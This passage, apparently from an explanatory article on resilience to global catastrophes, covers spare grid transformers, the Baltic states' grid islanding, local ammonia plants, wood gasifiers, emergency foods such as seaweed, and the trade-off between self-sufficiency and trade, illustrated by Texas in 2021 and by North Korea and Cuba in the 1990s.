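A burnt-out transformer has to be replaced with a spare, because manual controls can't do its job. A new unit can take two years or more, but in a 2012 test American engineers moved three emergency transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working within a week. A reserve of 100 transformers at $5 million each would cost $500 million, plus storage and maintenance. It could greatly shorten a regional disaster but would meet only a small part of the need in a worldwide one.

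Networks that can split into independent parts may keep a failure from spreading. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian-controlled power grid and ran their own for about a day before joining the continental European grid. The project cost about €1.6 billion and took years. The three countries could still draw some power through undersea cables, so the test did not prove that they could manage entirely alone.

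Local fertiliser plants would protect farms from events such as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A small solar-powered plant that began operating on a farm near Nairobi in 2023 can make about a tonne of ammonia a day. Over a year, that ammonia would contain about 300 tonnes of nitrogen, enough for 6,000 hectares at 50 kilograms per hectare. Supplying all the nitrogen fertiliser farmers now use would take more than 350,000 such plants. The plants could run without a national grid, but they would eventually need parts from distant factories.

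Wood gas could keep some tractors working after diesel ran low. A gasifier heats wood with too little air to burn it completely, which produces carbon monoxide and hydrogen that an engine can burn. Europeans ran around a million vehicles this way during the Second World War. In 1989, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency published plans for a simple gasifier that mechanics could build from ordinary metal containers. Engineers had already tested the design on a tractor.

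Replacing the 111 million tonnes of diesel that farms use each year with wood gas would take roughly 400 million tonnes of dry wood, about a fifth of the world's current wood harvest. Diesel engines normally need a little diesel to ignite the gas, so wood gas would make the remaining diesel last longer but would not eliminate the need for it. Distributing plans for gasifiers, which turn wood into gas, would be cheap to do in advance, but workshops would need months to build enough of them.

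80,000 Hours' *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone* discusses emergency foods such as sugar made from wood fibre in converted paper mills, seaweed, and protein made by bacteria that feed on natural gas. Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, has studied such foods mainly for catastrophes that block sunlight but leave industry working. They are less suited to an industrial collapse, because paper mills and bacterial food plants would be useless without power.

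Seaweed needs less equipment. A 2024 study led by Florian Jehn modelled its growth after a nuclear war and estimated that farms could grow the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Much of that would have to go to animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat it in large amounts. Growers would also need huge quantities of rope, which would be hard to make without factories.

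### The trade-off in becoming self-sufficient

A self-sufficient country avoids shortages that begin abroad, but if it gives up trade, it has no one to buy from when its own harvest fails. Suppose a country needs 100 tonnes of grain a year. If it grows all 100 and a drought destroys a fifth, it is 20 tonnes short. If it grows 60 and imports 40, the same drought destroys only 12 tonnes, which it can replace by buying more abroad. But if trade stops, it is 40 tonnes short even with a full harvest.

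Harvest failures are much more common than a complete halt to trade, so trade usually makes the country safer. But a halt to trade causes a shortage twice as large, which could kill far more than twice as many people, because most people can survive a year on slightly less food but not on 60 percent of their usual amount. A reserve of 20 tonnes would cover the whole loss in the self-sufficient country and half the shortage in the trading one. If the trading country had enough animals, it could then close much of the remaining gap by feeding them less grain.

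Grid planners face the same choice. Texas has few connections to other American grids, and when extreme cold shut down many of its power stations in February 2021, it could import only about one gigawatt. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and at least 246 people died in the storm. Neighbouring grids also lost power stations in the cold, but they imported up to 13 gigawatts from further east and had much smaller power cuts. Strong connections that can open in an emergency would have given Texas that help without permanently exposing it to failures elsewhere.

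North Korea and Cuba show how much the outcome can depend on what a country does after its suppliers fail. Both lost much of their fuel and fertiliser in the early 1990s, when Soviet support ended. North Korea had tried to grow nearly all its own food on limited farmland, using large amounts of fertiliser. Its harvests shrank, floods made the shortage worse, and the government was slow to seek help. Demographers' estimates of the death toll range from about 240,000 to a million.

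Cubans went hungry, and adults lost about five kilograms on average, but the country avoided mass starvation. It bred oxen to replace its tractors, as Rodriguez described in 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, and people planted gardens in the cities. It also had a warmer climate and kept importing much of its food.
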